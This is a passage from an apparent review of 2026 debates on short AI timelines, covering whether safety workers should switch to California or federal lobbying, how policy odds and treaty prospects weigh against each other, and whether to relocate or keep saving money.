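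The larger problem is that everyone reads the same essay and may make the same move. If half of the 500 people in AI safety governance went to lobby California's legislature, there would be about two of them for every legislator, and the people already working there would spend the session training newcomers. It makes sense to find out who has already moved before moving, as Moses tried to do with his survey of California. Someone who reads the essay in March might rightly decide differently from someone who read it in November, because others may have moved by then.

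Recruiting outsiders avoids part of the trade-off. Someone who leaves a law firm to become a lobbyist, for example, isn't giving up slow work in the field. In another undated comment, Jurkovic says it is an especially good time to encourage smart friends who don't work on AI safety to switch to it.

A similar argument supports planning around a broad range of dates. Forecasters disagree with one another by years, and each usually gives a wide range. Someone might see a 40% chance that the decisive period comes by the end of 2027, a 30% chance that it comes between 2028 and 2031, and a 30% chance that it comes after that. Planning only for 2027 or earlier would neglect the 60% chance that it comes later. After 2031, the US will have a different president, the leading companies may be different, and voters may care far more about AI. Arguments written for this year's officials will be out of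 date by then, but trained people and working institutions could adapt. A broad range still gives people reason to change what they're doing now, because it includes the early dates.

Mowshowitz's standard is that a plan should work if 2027 is decisive and have a fallback if it isn't. A field can meet this standard more easily than a person can, but someone with a single job can still partly meet it, for example by working on a bill that would be useful in 2027 and worth reintroducing in 2029 if it failed. If the lobbyists succeed in slowing AI down, work that pays off later becomes more valuable, because negotiators would need treaty terms to discuss and safety researchers would need projects that could use the extra time.

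Another approach is to look for actions worth taking no matter when AGI arrives. A person who thinks the risk has been too high for years can campaign for a pause without checking each new forecast, and better security at AI companies would help whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2035. But the timing still affects whom to ask. A campaigner might work towards a treaty if AGI is ten years away, but would do better to start with a company or a governor if it is ten months away.

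Many people don't face this choice. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, calls switching to full-time work on the problem "fantastic" but says most people can't do it. He says most Americans, Europeans and Australians already worry about the pace of AI, but few treat it as a top priority. He wants voters to care more and to tell politicians so, since politicians are particularly afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. Writing to a representative takes an evening, so it takes hardly any time away from long-term work.

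### Whether policy is too slow

Some people who accept the short timeline have given up on legislation. Hashim and colleagues call this premature and defeatist. They think the odds of federal legislation are poor if only a handful of months remain, but far from zero, and they cite a revised FRONTIER Act that adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. They put more hope in the states. On 19 November, six days after Jurkovic posted his essay, Becerra said he would work with California's legislature from January to carry out the recommendations Newsom had commissioned.

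They also quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who thinks people in the Bay Area are wrong about how quickly Congress can act. She argues that anyone who gives up on laws and treaties is left trying to persuade the companies to pace themselves, which she calls "a terrible plan". Persuading the companies is the first item on Jurkovic's list, but he puts California second, so he doesn't rely on the companies alone.

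In *Fresh Frier's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user Fresh Frier is much more optimistic than either, and gives about a 70% chance that timely government action over the next three years will avoid most short-term risks. Fresh Frier's reasons include the popularity of AI safety policies, the difficulty of publicly opposing a ban on recursive self-improvement, and the weakness of industry lobbying after the Hugging Face break-in and the Republicans' heavy midterm defeat. If success were equally likely in each year until it happened, the chance in the first year would be about 33%. Even if Fresh Frier is right, the government could therefore fail to act before Jurkovic's deadline.

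Interest in Congress is growing. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, and says the number had been doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, it would reach roughly 180 of the 535 members by mid-2027. But discussing a risk is much easier than voting to restrain the country's most valuable companies, and the essay counts only about three members who push for safety even when it requires some personal sacrifice.

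The greatest gains from policy may come after Jurkovic's 12 months. The same essay reports Greenblatt's tentative estimate that a strong, well-enforced international agreement with a slowdown would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%, though he has since estimated a smaller reduction. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* depends on the US and China reaching such an agreement by 2029. In an undated comment, Jurkovic puts the chance of a sane global agreement above 20%. People with rare expertise in Chinese politics or arms control should therefore be slow to switch to state policy work in Sacramento, because a state law could allow more time for a treaty, but negotiating one would still require people who know how.

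### Where to spend 2027 and 2028

Jurkovic often meets people who don't want to live in the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington. He advises them to think of spending 2027 and 2028 there as a work trip of a few years, after which they can go home. He argues that these may be the highest-stakes years in history, and that people close to the companies and the government can influence them much more.

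Jurkovic adds three qualifications. Someone willing to make such a move only once might wait until the decisive period looks more certain. People who think they will probably die within the next year may prefer to spend their last months with their families. And some may dislike the place so much that their work suffers, although he finds this hard to imagine and thinks they could avoid most of the loss.

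On a one-year timeline, someone who waits for certainty and doesn't move until September 2027 would barely have met anyone by November. The right place also depends on the work. The Bay Area suits lab advocacy and Washington suits federal lobbying, but California's legislature meets in Sacramento, about 90 miles from San Francisco. An evaluator may need to work in a company's offices, while someone drafting a bill could do much of the work from anywhere and travel for important meetings. A partner's job, children at school or a visa could make even a temporary move difficult.

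Any plan that needs people to work as hard as they can through 2027 also has to allow for health problems and changes at work. Worley, who had organised his life around the risks of superintelligent AI since 2001, announced on 15 November that he had decided to give up on saving the world. He wrote that a concussion in July, his fourth, and a larger role at work had for a while kept him from deciding what to do next.

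The same question applies to saving money. Annapurna (2026) asked in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* whether other LessWrong users were saving or working less because of shorter timelines. Both people who replied advised against it. One of them, Ustice, was trying to be more careful with money, and pointed out that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the 20% chance of having a whole life ahead. Savings also make it easier to take a risky one-year job, or to leave one.

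Jurkovic hedges similarly in *What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027* (2026), posted two days before the essay. He says he would probably go on an indefinite school strike to demand an AI pause, but he would talk to his parents first and consider the harm to his education, "because timelines might be long after all". If an indefinite strike seemed too much, he might organise timed walk-outs with his class instead.
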